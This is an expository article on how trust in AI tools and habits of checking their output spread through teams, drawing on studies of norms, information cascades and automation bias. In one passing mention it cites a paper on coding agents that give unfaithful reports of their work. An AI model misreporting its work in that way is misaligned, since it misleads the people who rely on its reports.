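# How trust in AI tools spreads within professional teams

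## What it means for trust in AI to spread through a team

Many people now work with AI tools that draft code, read scans, summarise documents or score loan applications. The tools make mistakes, so someone has to decide each time whether to check the output or accept it. Few people decide this alone. They watch what senior staff do, pick up habits from colleagues, and follow any written rules from their employer or regulator. Over months, a team develops a shared way of treating the tool, which may or may not suit how reliable the tool is.

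Researchers studied parts of this process long before the current AI tools existed. Engineering psychologists studied pilots and plant operators who relied too heavily on automatic systems or refused to use them. Social psychologists studied how people infer the right behaviour from what others do, and economists showed mathematically how sensible people can end up making the same mistake by copying one another. Their ideas apply fairly well to AI, but only with careful wording, because "trust" in everyday speech covers several different things.

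### Trust, reliance and checking

Suppose an engineer on a team that runs a payments system is reviewing a pull request, a proposed edit that needs approval before it joins the shared code. An AI coding tool wrote the change. She thinks the tool is careless with rare cases and has said so at lunch, but the release is in forty minutes and the change looks tidy, so she scrolls to the bottom and approves it.

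She has little trust in the tool, but she relies on it completely and checks almost none of its output. Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a tool when its errors could cause them harm. Reliance means acting on the tool's output, whatever the person believes about it. Checking is any step a person takes to find out whether an output is right before using it. Conversely, a colleague who thinks the tool is wonderful may still test every line because the company requires it.

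Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, made the same distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and argued that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Workload, self-confidence and time also affect reliance. In one of their examples, the reverse of the engineer's, an operator trusts an automatic controller and intends to use it but lacks the time to switch it on. With a coding tool, a shortage of time encourages acceptance, because approving code takes a click and checking it may take an hour. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, lists time pressure among the reasons developers accept unverified code, along with the cost of running the models and a weak grasp of what the code does.

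Counting approvals is therefore not enough to measure trust, though it is tempting because approvals are easy to count. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) repeats a warning from Baltes and colleagues that accepting a tool's work, or relying on it, is not a sufficient measure of trust.

Checking is hard to measure as well. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations review pull requests while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Human programmers had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was complex. The length of their eye jumps, which the researchers used as a proxy for thoroughness, hardly changed, so they apparently spent more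 time without reading more closely. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not score who found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped reviewers catch any.

A team should aim for calibrated reliance, which means accepting a tool's output where it is dependable and checking it where it is not. A team can trust a tool with routine test code, for example, and distrust the same tool with currency conversion. People err both by relying on a tool too much and by relying on it too little. Automation bias is an error of the first kind, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Lee and See's review describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours.

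Professionals can also trust AI too little, a failure that gets less attention. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify pictures of skin lesions, first alone and then with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Doctors who were right at first kept their answer about 86% of the time when the advice was wrong, but doctors who were wrong at first switched only about 10% of the time when the advice was right. The AI's help raised accuracy by about 1%. These doctors would have done better by accepting more advice, so a rise in acceptance is not necessarily bad.

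### Two kinds of norm and three routes

A descriptive norm is what people see others in their group do. An injunctive norm is what they think the group approves or disapproves of. The distinction comes from *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), which tested it in a hospital car park. Returning drivers found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The experimenters switched the floor between littered and clean every two hours. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both conditions, yet 41% of drivers dropped the handbill when the floor was littered and 11% when it was clean. When a stooge first drew drivers' attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of them, the gap widened to 54% against 6%.

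Everyone in a company may know the policy that tells staff to verify all AI output, but new employees still look at whether their colleagues follow it, much as people who know the norm against littering still look at whether others have littered.

The new starter can pick up habits of accepting and checking AI output by three routes. In senior modelling, juniors take their standard from what more senior people visibly do. In peer imitation, people take it from colleagues of similar rank. The third route is an institutional rule, a written requirement from an employer, profession or regulator that sets out who must check output and when. Peers mostly supply a descriptive norm, which shows what people do. Seniors also supply, to some extent, an injunctive norm, which shows what is approved of, because they hand out praise, blame and promotions. A rule is injunctive by definition but often gives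 little practical guidance. Khojah and colleagues note that company policies tend to call for verification without specifying how to do it. Seniors and peers also influence trust through what they say. Lee and See count reputation and gossip among the sources of trust for people with no experience of their own, and *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research in which the experiences that peers share shape developers' trust in code generators.

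It is unclear whether seniors or peers matter more. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) gave 245 people a story about a new employee at a consulting firm who sees that either the boss or the colleagues usually ask either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help with a certain kind of project. The employee follows the pattern or breaks it, and the client dislikes the result. On a five-point scale, participants rated the employee's regret about 0.25 points higher when the employee broke the pattern than when they followed it, and 0.89 points higher when they used AI than when they asked the analyst. Whether the pattern was the boss's or the colleagues' made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the influence of seniors' example, because participants were imagining an office, the story deliberately left out any hint of what the boss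 approved of, and regret doesn't directly measure whether people check AI output.

The story has one realistic detail. The new employee walks round and sees who asks the AI tool, but doesn't see what those people did with the answers or whether they compared them with anything.

In real offices, too, colleagues often see only the merged code, the finished slide or the signed report. A check that finds nothing usually leaves no trace, and one that finds an error often ends in a quiet correction, after which everybody else sees a sound piece of work that a tool helped to make. Checked output looks just like unchecked output, whereas a clean floor in the car park was easy to tell from a dirty one. A newcomer who learns by watching will therefore underestimate how much checking goes on and overestimate how good the tool is without it.

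If that is right, people will pick up acceptance from seniors and peers more easily than checking, even when those colleagues check a good deal themselves, and the spread of checking will depend on written rules or on practices that leave a trace, such as code review comments. One reason to doubt this hypothesis is that people retell stories about embarrassing errors, and one such story might teach more caution than many silent approvals teach acceptance. It would also count against the hypothesis if checking spread between people even where nobody could see it being done, or if making checks visible made no difference. The examples from hospitals, banks and software companies will show how far the hypothesis holds.

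### When a check is worth making

None of this makes the spread of acceptance a bad thing in itself, because checks cost time. Let p be the probability that an output contains a serious error, d the chance that a check finds the error if it is there, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. On average the check saves p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose the check catches half of all errors (d = 0.5), a missed error costs $10,000, and the check takes $60 of an engineer's time. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100, which is more than it costs. If the tool improves until only 0.5% are wrong, the same check saves $25 and is no longer worth doing. The break-even error rate is 1.2%, so a team that checks less this year than last may have correctly noticed that its tool's error rate fell below that level.

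So reports of declining caution can't be judged without more information. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. One participant recalled working "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Another said that the time spent asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure had gone up. Both may have been right about their own work, depending on p and on how much harm an error would have done in each case.

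The rule also shows how people can skip worthwhile checks even when they judge the tool correctly. The engineer with the five o'clock release bears c herself, in lost time, while most of L falls on customers and whoever is on call that night. If she would bear only a tenth of the loss, a check at a 2% error rate is worth $100 to the company but $10 to her. The quality of the check matters too. A tired skim that catches one error in five is worth $40 at that error rate, so it isn't worth spending $60 on. The sensible response is to improve the check, but a reviewer who notices only that her checks never find anything may well stop making them.

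The error rate p is hard to estimate because people have to learn it from experience, which accumulates slowly. Suppose an engineer whose checks catch half of all errors has found none. At a 2% error rate, each check has a 1% chance of finding an error, so she needs about 300 clean checks in a row to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. If she stops checking, she no longer gathers this evidence, and an outage may be how she learns that a new version of the tool has pushed the error rate back over 1.2%.

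Hardly anyone checks an AI tool's work 300 times on one kind of task, so people rely on evidence from colleagues. This is reasonable, but if they can learn only what their colleagues decided, it works much less well than one would expect.

### How a team can copy its way to the wrong answer

In an information cascade, one person after another copies earlier choices and disregards their own evidence. The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), in which people decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something. In a version for AI tools, team members decide in turn whether to accept a tool's output without checking it. At the start, the tool is equally likely to deserve this trust or not. Each person has a private impression of the tool that is right 70% of the time, and sees what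 earlier people decided but not why.

If the tool deserves trust, the first person, who goes by her own impression, accepts it with probability 0.7. The second person can infer her impression from her choice. If his own impression agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two impressions cancel and he tosses a coin. Both therefore accept with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 59.5%. Both refuse with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 19.5%, and they split in the remaining 21%.

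The third person has a bad impression of the tool, but she has seen the first two people accept it. She knows that the first person's impression was good and that the second's probably was. Weighing those against her own, she still puts the odds at about 57% in the tool's favour, and she accepts. She would also have accepted with a good impression, so the fourth person learns nothing from her decision. Everyone after her is in the same position, and even when forty people have accepted the tool, their decisions rest on the impressions of only the first two.

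After two people, 59.5% of groups are in a correct cascade, 19.5% are in a wrong one and 21% are in neither. The undecided groups start again and divide in the same proportions, until about 75% of all groups have settled on the right answer and 25% on the wrong one. The odds are the same for a tool that does not deserve acceptance, so about a quarter of teams would end up accepting its output. A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time. Watching the others lowers that only to about 25%, even in a very large team. If the same people had told each other their impressions, a large team would almost always have been right.

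Seniority can make things worse. If everyone knows that the first person's judgement is even slightly better than the rest, the second person defers at once, and so does everyone after them. If the senior person is right 71% of the time and each colleague 70%, the whole team is right 71% of the time, against 75% for a team of equals. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of research, describes an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority.

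Real teams break most of the model's assumptions. Engineers talk to each other, sometimes find out later whether the code worked, do not decide one after another, and have different stakes. These differences help prevent wrong cascades, but less than it might seem. The 2021 review describes a version of the model in which each person also learns the private signal of the person just before them, and wrong cascades can still last forever. They can also survive when everyone sees how earlier choices turned out, because a group that has settled on one option may never try the other. People also tend to double-count, reading ten approvals as ten separate judgements when eight of them were copies. In models with that bias, people become very sure of the wrong answer.

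Two of the variations in the review bear directly on checking. The first drops the basic model's assumption that gathering private evidence takes no effort. If it takes even a little, people eventually stop gathering evidence and rely on earlier decisions, and checking always takes some effort. In the second, a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, people can see how many others have adopted something but not how many declined, and they do not know their own place in the queue. A cascade can then form only on adoption, and in a large population one always does, whether or not the thing is any good. This is about as close as theory comes to supporting the idea that acceptance spreads more easily than checking. The result fails once people have some idea of how many came before them. A newcomer who knows that twenty colleagues have had the tool for a year, and sees three of them using it, can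 draw conclusions from the seventeen who are not.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. A single piece of public news can be enough to make people consult their own judgement again, even if it is weaker evidence than one person's private impression. Conformity enforced by punishment or reward is harder to disrupt. If a team readily accepts a tool but stops trusting it after one small, well-publicised error, the acceptance plausibly came from copying. If the error changes nothing, the team may have been accepting the tool because of the boss's wishes or the workload.

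### Telling influence from resemblance

Suppose a researcher finds that engineers who have stopped checking an AI tool's output tend to work next to others who have stopped. They may have copied one another. But homophily, the tendency of similar people to cluster, can look like influence, because relaxed engineers may befriend each other or choose the same teams. The engineers may also share a manager who sets tight deadlines, in which case each would have stopped checking even without the others' example.

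In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) use a question parents ask to illustrate the difficulty: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? You might say yes because your friend's example inspires you, because you became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because you are both standing on a bridge that is falling down. Only in the first case would holding your friend back affect whether you jump.

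Their central result is that observation alone cannot in general separate influence from homophily when the trait that draws people together is unmeasured. Suppose two engineers are friends, and people with similar temperaments tend to become friends. What one did last month is evidence of her temperament, and therefore of her friend's, which affects what he does this month. Her past behaviour therefore predicts his future behaviour even if neither has ever noticed how the other works. Knowing who acted first or observing the pair for longer does not solve the problem.

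Researchers can also mistake copying for the effect of personal traits. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which people copied their neighbours at random and their traits had no effect on their choices. Because similar people tended to be connected, traits still came to predict choices, and in one run the association reversed direction partway through. Similarly, a survey might find that security specialists distrust AI tools, and researchers might attribute this to their training when the specialists had only been copying each other. This problem can affect any purely observational study, including the research on Microsoft engineers and on radiology departments.

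Researchers can do a little to separate influence from similarity. They can measure the traits likely to make colleagues alike and adjust for them, but this works only if they have thought of the right traits. They can also look at people who are just as similar but have no way to influence each other. If an engineer's habits match those of a former classmate at another company as closely as those of the person at the next desk, influence probably explains little of the similarity between the two coworkers.

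A randomized experiment is a much better way to test whether one person's use of an AI tool influences colleagues, and it would be inexpensive and safe. Researchers would recruit several dozen teams that use the same tool and randomly choose one member of each. In a random half of the teams, that person would note in every pull request what she checked and what she found. In the other half, the chosen person would check just as carefully but say nothing about it. The researchers would then plant known errors in the tool's output and count how many the other team members catch while working as usual. Random assignment would balance friendships, managers and deadlines on average, so a difference in errors caught could be attributed to what colleagues saw. Choosing a senior person in some teams and a junior one in others would separate the influence of senior staff from imitation among peers,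 and a further group of teams could receive only a written rule. Researchers would have to measure trust separately with a questionnaire, since colleagues might catch more errors without trusting the tool less.

Assigning new staff to teams at random is a weaker substitute that an employer might accept more readily. It deals with homophily, because newcomers do not choose their colleagues, but it cannot remove the effects of the boss and workload that newcomers share with those colleagues once they join.

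## Experiments on whose trust in AI people copy

In the closest experiments to that one, researchers plant an opinion in a team instead of a checking habit. One member praises or criticizes the AI, and the researchers look at whether the others come to agree. Such work is recent. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee, said that reputation and gossip might become more important to trust as AI systems took on more independent roles. However, its model of trust included only two parties, so it could not describe a third person's influence.

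In many of these experiments, the AI is a teammate with its own job, such as flying an aircraft. A photographer working with an AI pilot learns how well it flies mostly by being on the same mission, whereas an engineer can test a block of code before merging it. The results are therefore much more informative about trust than about how people check an AI's work.

### Distrust in the drone teams

In *"If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To"*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) linked two teams on a simulated reconnaissance mission. Each team had two humans and one AI, and the 40 participants joined from different parts of the United States. In the drone exercise that these researchers use, a navigator plans the route and passes on the restrictions at each target. A pilot sets the speed and altitude, and a third crew member asks for adjustments until the camera settings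 fit, then takes the photograph. They work at separate stations and communicate by chat. Nobody can photograph a target alone, so even someone who doubts the AI has to work with it.

The exercise introduces trust or distrust through a "spreader", a crew member who expresses confidence or suspicion in chat messages and acts accordingly. The spreader can be a person or an apparent AI secretly operated by an experimenter. Distrust here includes suspecting bad intentions and wanting to protect oneself from the other party's actions, as well as doubting their skill. An office worker may find a summarising tool sloppy without suspecting it of bad intentions or wanting protection from it.

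Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. Within a team, people formed their view by working with the AI directly. Between teams, they had less information, and negative word of mouth had more effect. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, draws a similar distinction between trust based on observing an AI and trust acquired from social surroundings. Participants also placed more trust in spreaders from their own team, which makes it more striking that warnings spread between teams.

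The remark in the paper's title suggests how people can apply a warning to cases that the evidence for it doesn't cover. The speaker had picked up another team's doubts about its AI and applied them to their own team's AI. In workplaces, two departments often use the same tool, and this inference can be sensible if they use it for similar tasks. But a legal department's bad experience with invented case citations is poor evidence about how well the tool formats spreadsheets.

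The study had only forty participants, and they were not independent observations because people in linked teams influenced one another during the mission. If all four humans in each pair of linked teams were participants, there were only ten pairs, and one unusually persuasive person could shift a whole pair. The direction of the result is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish its size.

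### Why one warning can outweigh many endorsements

Bad news about a tool should spread further than good news even among perfectly sensible people. Suppose a good tool gets 1% of tasks wrong and a poor one gets 10% wrong, and a listener doesn't know which kind her team has. A colleague says the tool got a task right. That would happen 99% of the time with a good tool and 90% of the time with a poor one, so the report shifts the odds in the tool's favour by a factor of only

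0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

If the colleague says the tool got the task wrong, the odds shift against it by a factor of

0.10 / 0.01 = 10

It takes about 24 reports of success to offset one report of failure. This can happen even if nobody is gullible or prejudiced against AI.

The calculation assumes that the colleague picked a task at random to talk about, but people like to talk about failures. Suppose he has used the tool 200 times and mentions only the time it went wrong. A good tool would fail at least once in 200 tasks with a probability of 87%, and a poor one almost certainly would, so his story raises the odds that the tool is poor by a factor of only about 1.15. A listener who treats it as a factor of 10 greatly overestimates the evidence against the tool. She could avoid the mistake by asking how often the tool had worked, but people rarely ask this, and someone in another department can't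 work it out for herself. That may be part of the reason why hearsay had a larger effect between the drone teams than within them.

### Which colleagues people believe

For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (2025), Duan's group also interviewed 36 people about what had influenced them when they worked in three-member teams where a human or an AI spread trust in or distrust of an AI teammate. People adopted the spreader's opinion more readily when they found the spreader trustworthy, and the researchers attribute this to a mixture of social and cognitive processes.

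The mix of reasons for copying a colleague's view affects whether the view lasts and whether it changes how people use the AI. If someone adopts a respected colleague's view because the colleague probably knows something, that view should weaken once she has seen enough of the AI's work herself. Someone who goes along to keep the team friendly may repeat the view in meetings but use the AI exactly as before. Interviews are good for discovering these processes but poor for measuring them, because people often don't know what changed their minds.

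*You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin, Briker and De Jong, 2025) reports two studies of how a human teammate influences a person's trust in AI. The first, an online experiment, measured how trustworthy people with work experience found an AI that existed only as software. The second used an AI with a physical body, put money at stake, and measured how far people acted on their trust. In both, the teammate's attitude to the AI strongly predicted the participant's own. This link disappeared when the participant thought the teammate less trustworthy.

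The second study was observational, so two people in it may treat a machine alike because both have watched the same machine. But shared experience alone should make colleagues alike whether or not one trusts the other, and the link vanished where that trust was missing. This is evidence of real influence, though not conclusive, because people who distrust their colleagues may differ in other ways, including how they treat machines. The online experiment also supports copying, which makes it the more likely explanation.

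Both studies concern an employee and a teammate, with no boss and no newcomer, so they are only indirect evidence about whether juniors copy seniors. Seniors usually have more credibility, so juniors should adopt their opinions more often. But people who earn credibility in one area are also trusted in others. A partner at a bank who is excellent at valuing companies may have used the AI tool only twice. If juniors defer to her on the tool because she is right about companies, favouring credible people's opinions doesn't help them judge the tool. An experiment could test this by making the respected teammate an expert on the task who had visibly never used the AI.

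*The evolution of trust research in human-AI teams*, an overview from Poznań University of Economics and Business that draws on the interviews and on Erengin and colleagues, concludes that a respected colleague's endorsement raises trust and that scepticism spreads similarly. The drone experiment found that scepticism had more influence. These findings can be reconciled, because a single measure of how one person's trust predicts another's can show that high trust goes with high and low with low, but not whether people move further down than up. Testing that requires a neutral condition to compare both directions with.

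In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 participants played a resource-allocation game with an AI and a confederate, a person secretly working for the researchers who had learned to express high, neutral or low trust in the AI. Because the researchers chose the confederate's attitude in advance, they could tell who influenced whom. The main finding was that lower trust went with more mirroring of words, which the researchers interpret as a response to uncertainty. If so, unsure people may sound as if they agree before they have made up their minds, and a manager who judges a team's view of a tool from its chat messages may be misled. However, there were only about 14 participants for each attitude, so anything short of a large difference would be easy to miss.

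### A new consultant and an unhappy client

In the team experiments, someone speaks up about the AI, but a newcomer at work often has to go by what people do. The new employee in the consulting-firm story that Kornowicz and colleagues wrote for their experiment is in this position.

The researchers varied the usual practice (using AI or asking a senior analyst), whom she saw following it (her boss or her colleagues), and whether she followed it herself. This 2×2×2 design produced eight stories, all ending with the client's complaint. Each participant read one story and answered five questions about how much they regretted the decision.

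Of the 316 people who finished, the researchers dropped 59 who could not recall who had set the pattern, what it was and what the employee had done, and 12 who had read the story implausibly fast. The remaining 245 lived in the United Kingdom and were 43 years old on average, and between 22 and 36 of them read each story. Their average regret, on a scale from 1 to 5, was as follows.

| What the new employee did | She had watched her boss | She had watched her colleagues |
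|---|---|---|
| Used AI where the practice was to ask the analyst | 4.30 | 4.33 |
| Used AI where the practice was to use AI | 4.01 | 3.82 |
| Asked the analyst where the practice was to use AI | 3.42 | 3.10 |
| Asked the analyst where the practice was to ask the analyst | 3.28 | 3.13 |

The choice of AI added more regret than breaking with the usual practice did, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

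Breaking with the office's usual practice raised regret by 0.25 points on average, but mostly among employees who used AI. Combining the boss and colleague versions, their average regret was 4.32 when they went against the practice and 3.90 when using AI was the practice. For employees who asked the analyst, the figures were 3.25 and 3.19. In this story, at least, a norm of using AI reduced regret among those who used it and barely raised it among those who asked a human.

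In the researchers' regression, which adjusts for sex, age and education, choosing AI added 1.14 points of regret in an office that relied on the analyst and 0.62 points in an office that used AI. They present this reduction as a separate finding from the regret over breaking the norm. But both calculations compare the stories in which the employee broke the norm with those in which she followed it, so they are very nearly the same result and count as one piece of evidence.

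Participants' written answers gave reasons for avoiding AI that were unrelated to its accuracy, which help explain why the analyst was such a safe choice. Participants who had asked the analyst in an AI-using office tended to blame the analyst for the bad report. They seemed less able to blame the software, so they blamed themselves more. Some also worried about how using AI would look, and one expected to be "negatively judged if my colleagues found out I had used AI".

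Another participant, explaining the decision to use AI, wrote that since everyone else was using it, it must be seen as "a tried, tested and trusted method". Nobody in the story tests the tool, but the participant assumed it had been tested because colleagues were using it. People are likely to make this mistake if checking is hard to see. This is only one answer, though the researchers counted 61 that mentioned norms in some way. A useful next step would be to ask people directly how much checking they assume their colleagues do.

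Average regret differed by 0.16 points between people who had watched a boss and people who had watched colleagues, with a margin of error from about −0.03 to 0.36, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two sources are equal. This comparison also measures only whether people feel more regret overall after watching a boss. Testing whose example people feel more bound to follow requires comparing the extra regret from going against the boss with the extra regret from going against colleagues. The averages in the table put both at about 0.2 points, but by a rough calculation the gap between them could be as large as 0.4 in either direction, so the boss's example could matter much more or much less than the colleagues'.

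Kornowicz et al. suspect that the boss didn't stand out enough, since the boss asks for advice much as the colleagues do. They also cite research in which new employees saw low-ranking colleagues as more like themselves and so conformed more to them than to high-ranking ones. If the same holds for AI tools, a company that wants newcomers to check AI output would do better to show them last year's recruits doing it than to circulate a message from the managing director.

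The experiment offers a believable motive for copying but did not observe any, because the employee's choice was part of the story and participants never decided whether to use AI. To infer copying from their answers, one has to assume that people foresee the regret and act to avoid it. Some surely do, but others will use AI anyway because it is quick. The client also complained in every version of the story, although most working days do not end with a complaint.

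### Regret and real choices in earlier experiments

Kornowicz and colleagues took their method from Bogard and Shu's *Algorithm Aversion and the Aversion to Counter-Normative Decision Procedures* (2022), and report that the effects in that paper were much larger than their own. In those earlier experiments, breaking the norm mattered more than using an algorithm. When the algorithm was the norm, people came to prefer it, except in the consulting story, where their dislike shrank but did not disappear.

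The difference may come from the questions, since Bogard and Shu sometimes measured regret with a single item. It may also come from the stakes, since their scenarios included medical decisions and sports tasks with money involved, where a bad outcome hurts more than disappointing a client. If stakes are the reason, norms might reduce AI users' regret most where errors do the most harm. A doctor who used a diagnostic tool because everyone did would regret its mistake less than a doctor whose colleagues did not use it, even if the harm to the patient were the same. But Bogard and Shu's results, too, are mainly about regret, and they are weaker evidence about what people choose than the phrase "reversing algorithm aversion" suggests.

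In *Why trust an algorithm?*, Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018) asked participants to solve mazes and let them pay for help from an algorithm that they knew to be imperfect. The researchers varied the information participants received about the algorithm. According to Kornowicz and colleagues, seeing that others used it raised adoption more than learning about its accuracy did.

This choice can be reasonable, even though the buyer is paying for accuracy. An accuracy figure means little to someone who has never attempted the maze, whereas other people's willingness to pay suggests that the help is worth its price. But that suggestion is only as good as the judgement of those who paid. If they were also following the crowd, the numbers contain hardly any information, and the buyer has joined a cascade instead of using a measurement of accuracy.

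In the maze experiment, use of the algorithm spread. A person who paid for its help counted as adopting it whether they examined every turn it recommended or followed it into a dead end. That difference may be unimportant to a company that sells software licences, but it is central for a hospital.

### What more contagious distrust would mean at work

The hypothesis that people pick up acceptance more readily than checking could still hold even if distrust spreads more easily than trust in workplaces too. The laboratory ensures that somebody voices distrust, whereas in an office, doubts often stay private while visible approvals accumulate. Suppose a warning does three times as much to change a colleague's mind as a visible approval does, but she sees 20 approvals for every warning. If such influences simply add up, the approvals together have nearly seven times as much effect as the warning.

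Trust could fall quickly after a public failure. News of a serious error may reach everyone on the same day, and people who had kept quiet about their doubts may then voice them. A company would see long periods of growing acceptance interrupted by sudden losses of trust, even though the tool had barely changed. Managers might mistake the periods of growing acceptance for evidence that the tool was reliable.

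Mistaken distrust may also last longer than mistaken trust. A team that trusts a poor tool keeps using it and can learn from its errors if it notices them. A team that gives up on a good tool stops collecting evidence about it, and may not find out if the tool improves. The spread of distrust would make decisions worse among professionals who already accept too little good advice, like the dermatologists who rarely changed a wrong answer when the AI was right.

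The value of distrust depends on how people act on it. They may check the AI's output more, avoid the tool, or complain and accept its output as before. None of these experiments shows that a habit of checking spreads from one person to another, and changes in attitude may not change people's work at all. Wen Duan's CV lists a paper under review, *(Dis)Trust Contagion Without Performance Contagion*, whose title suggests that opinions about an AI can spread through teams without a corresponding change in performance.

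The wording of a warning probably matters too. If a colleague says only "I don't trust that thing," the listener doesn't know where to look and can only use the tool less or worry more. If the colleague says that it confuses net and gross revenue in older accounts, the listener knows what to check and can keep using the tool for everything else. Researchers could easily test this by having a confederate give each kind of warning to a different group, then counting how many planted errors each group finds.

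## Experiments with two people checking one automated system

Organisations often add a second person when one might overlook a machine's error. Airliners fly with two pilots, and some breast-screening services have two radiologists read each scan. Researchers studying this practice count how often people check the system and how many errors they miss, so their experiments are closer to daily work than those on how trust spreads between people. Most of the two-person experiments predate current AI tools and take place in simulated cockpits, chemical plants and inspection lines.

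### Two-person crews in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. The pilot steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. An automated aid announced events that called for a response. The experimenters told everyone that the aid was good but fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. In the pairs, the co-pilot helped watch the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

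The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. Missing an unannounced event was an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction was an error of commission. On average there were 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 of commission, and crews were no better than individuals at avoiding either kind. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion in the 2000 version of *Automation bias and errors*.

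If the two people's lapses had been unrelated, adding the second person would have cut the errors of omission to about 0.6. By a rough calculation from the spread of the scores, an experiment of this size would very probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could easily have missed one of half an error.

One likely explanation is that both crew members relied on the same aid. In another experiment in the report, students working alone with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same events. (The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.) The events were easy to spot for anyone who was looking, but a co-pilot who also waits for an announcement adds little. The multiplication problems may also have distracted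 the co-pilots, or some co-pilots may have noticed an event and not spoken up. Skitka did not record where anyone looked, so we can't tell these explanations apart from the results.

The research group published a companion experiment with professional pilots in 2001, and Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in their crews as well. But no pilots in that experiment flew alone, so it cannot show by itself whether having a second pilot reduced the bias.

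### How much a second checker can add

Suppose two people each catch 80% of a tool's errors and work independently. The first misses 20%, and the second misses 20% of those, so only 4% get past both.

If each person relaxes to catching 60% of errors because the other is there, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. That is four times as many as before, but still fewer than the 20% that one careful person misses. The pair would do no better than that person if each caught only about 55%. If each catches 60% and both overlook exactly the same errors, they miss 40%, twice as many as the one careful person.

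Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each person misses a share m of the errors and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

For the relaxed pair, m is 0.4, and a correlation of only 0.17 between their misses raises their joint miss rate to 20%. Moderate slacking and a slight overlap in misses can therefore cancel the whole benefit of the second person. Colleagues often have the same training and the same blind spots, and if both assume that nothing is wrong when a tool raises no alert, their misses will overlap heavily.

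Checking less because somebody else is also checking can be reasonable. In the earlier example of the payments team, a check that catches half of all errors costs $60 and saves $100 on average. A second, independent check of the same quality catches half of the remaining errors, which saves only $50, so it isn't worth making. If an error would cost $20,000, the second check saves $100 and is worth making, which is a reason to reserve second reviewers for risky work. Checking less becomes a problem when both people reason this way about the same item, each assuming that the other has made the first check.

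### Fewer checks when a partner shares the job

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task in a group than alone. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others join them. A common explanation is that people work hard only to the extent that they expect their effort to matter, and a second checker may reasonably doubt that theirs does.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for this in a simulated chemical plant. Thirty-six people spent 48 minutes ordering chemicals, exchanging coolant and monitoring an automated system that made 144 diagnoses of the plant's reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click open two readings. Some monitored the system alone, while others believed they shared the monitoring with a partner behind a partition and that only the pair's joint result would count.

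People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85. Pairs covered an average of 125, counting each diagnosis that at least one partner fully checked, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. Two partners together made about 169 full checks, about 50% more than one person alone, but covered only 11% more diagnoses because they often checked the same ones. If both had checked as many as people working alone and chosen independently, they would have covered about 137. Pairs covered more diagnoses than solo workers at first, but the gap nearly closed during the session as solo workers checked slightly more and people with partners checked slightly less.

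The 13 extra diagnoses that pairs covered may still be a real benefit, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. Because the automation never made a mistake, the experiment measured the loss of effort but not its consequences.

Other experiments did include failures. In a study of 46 people, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel's *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), those who shared the job checked less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures than those who worked alone. In the two experiments in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring and did not expect individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined both partners' results, pairs did no better than one person.

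Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. At that rate, crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger crews would eventually do worse.

### Strong partners and weak ones

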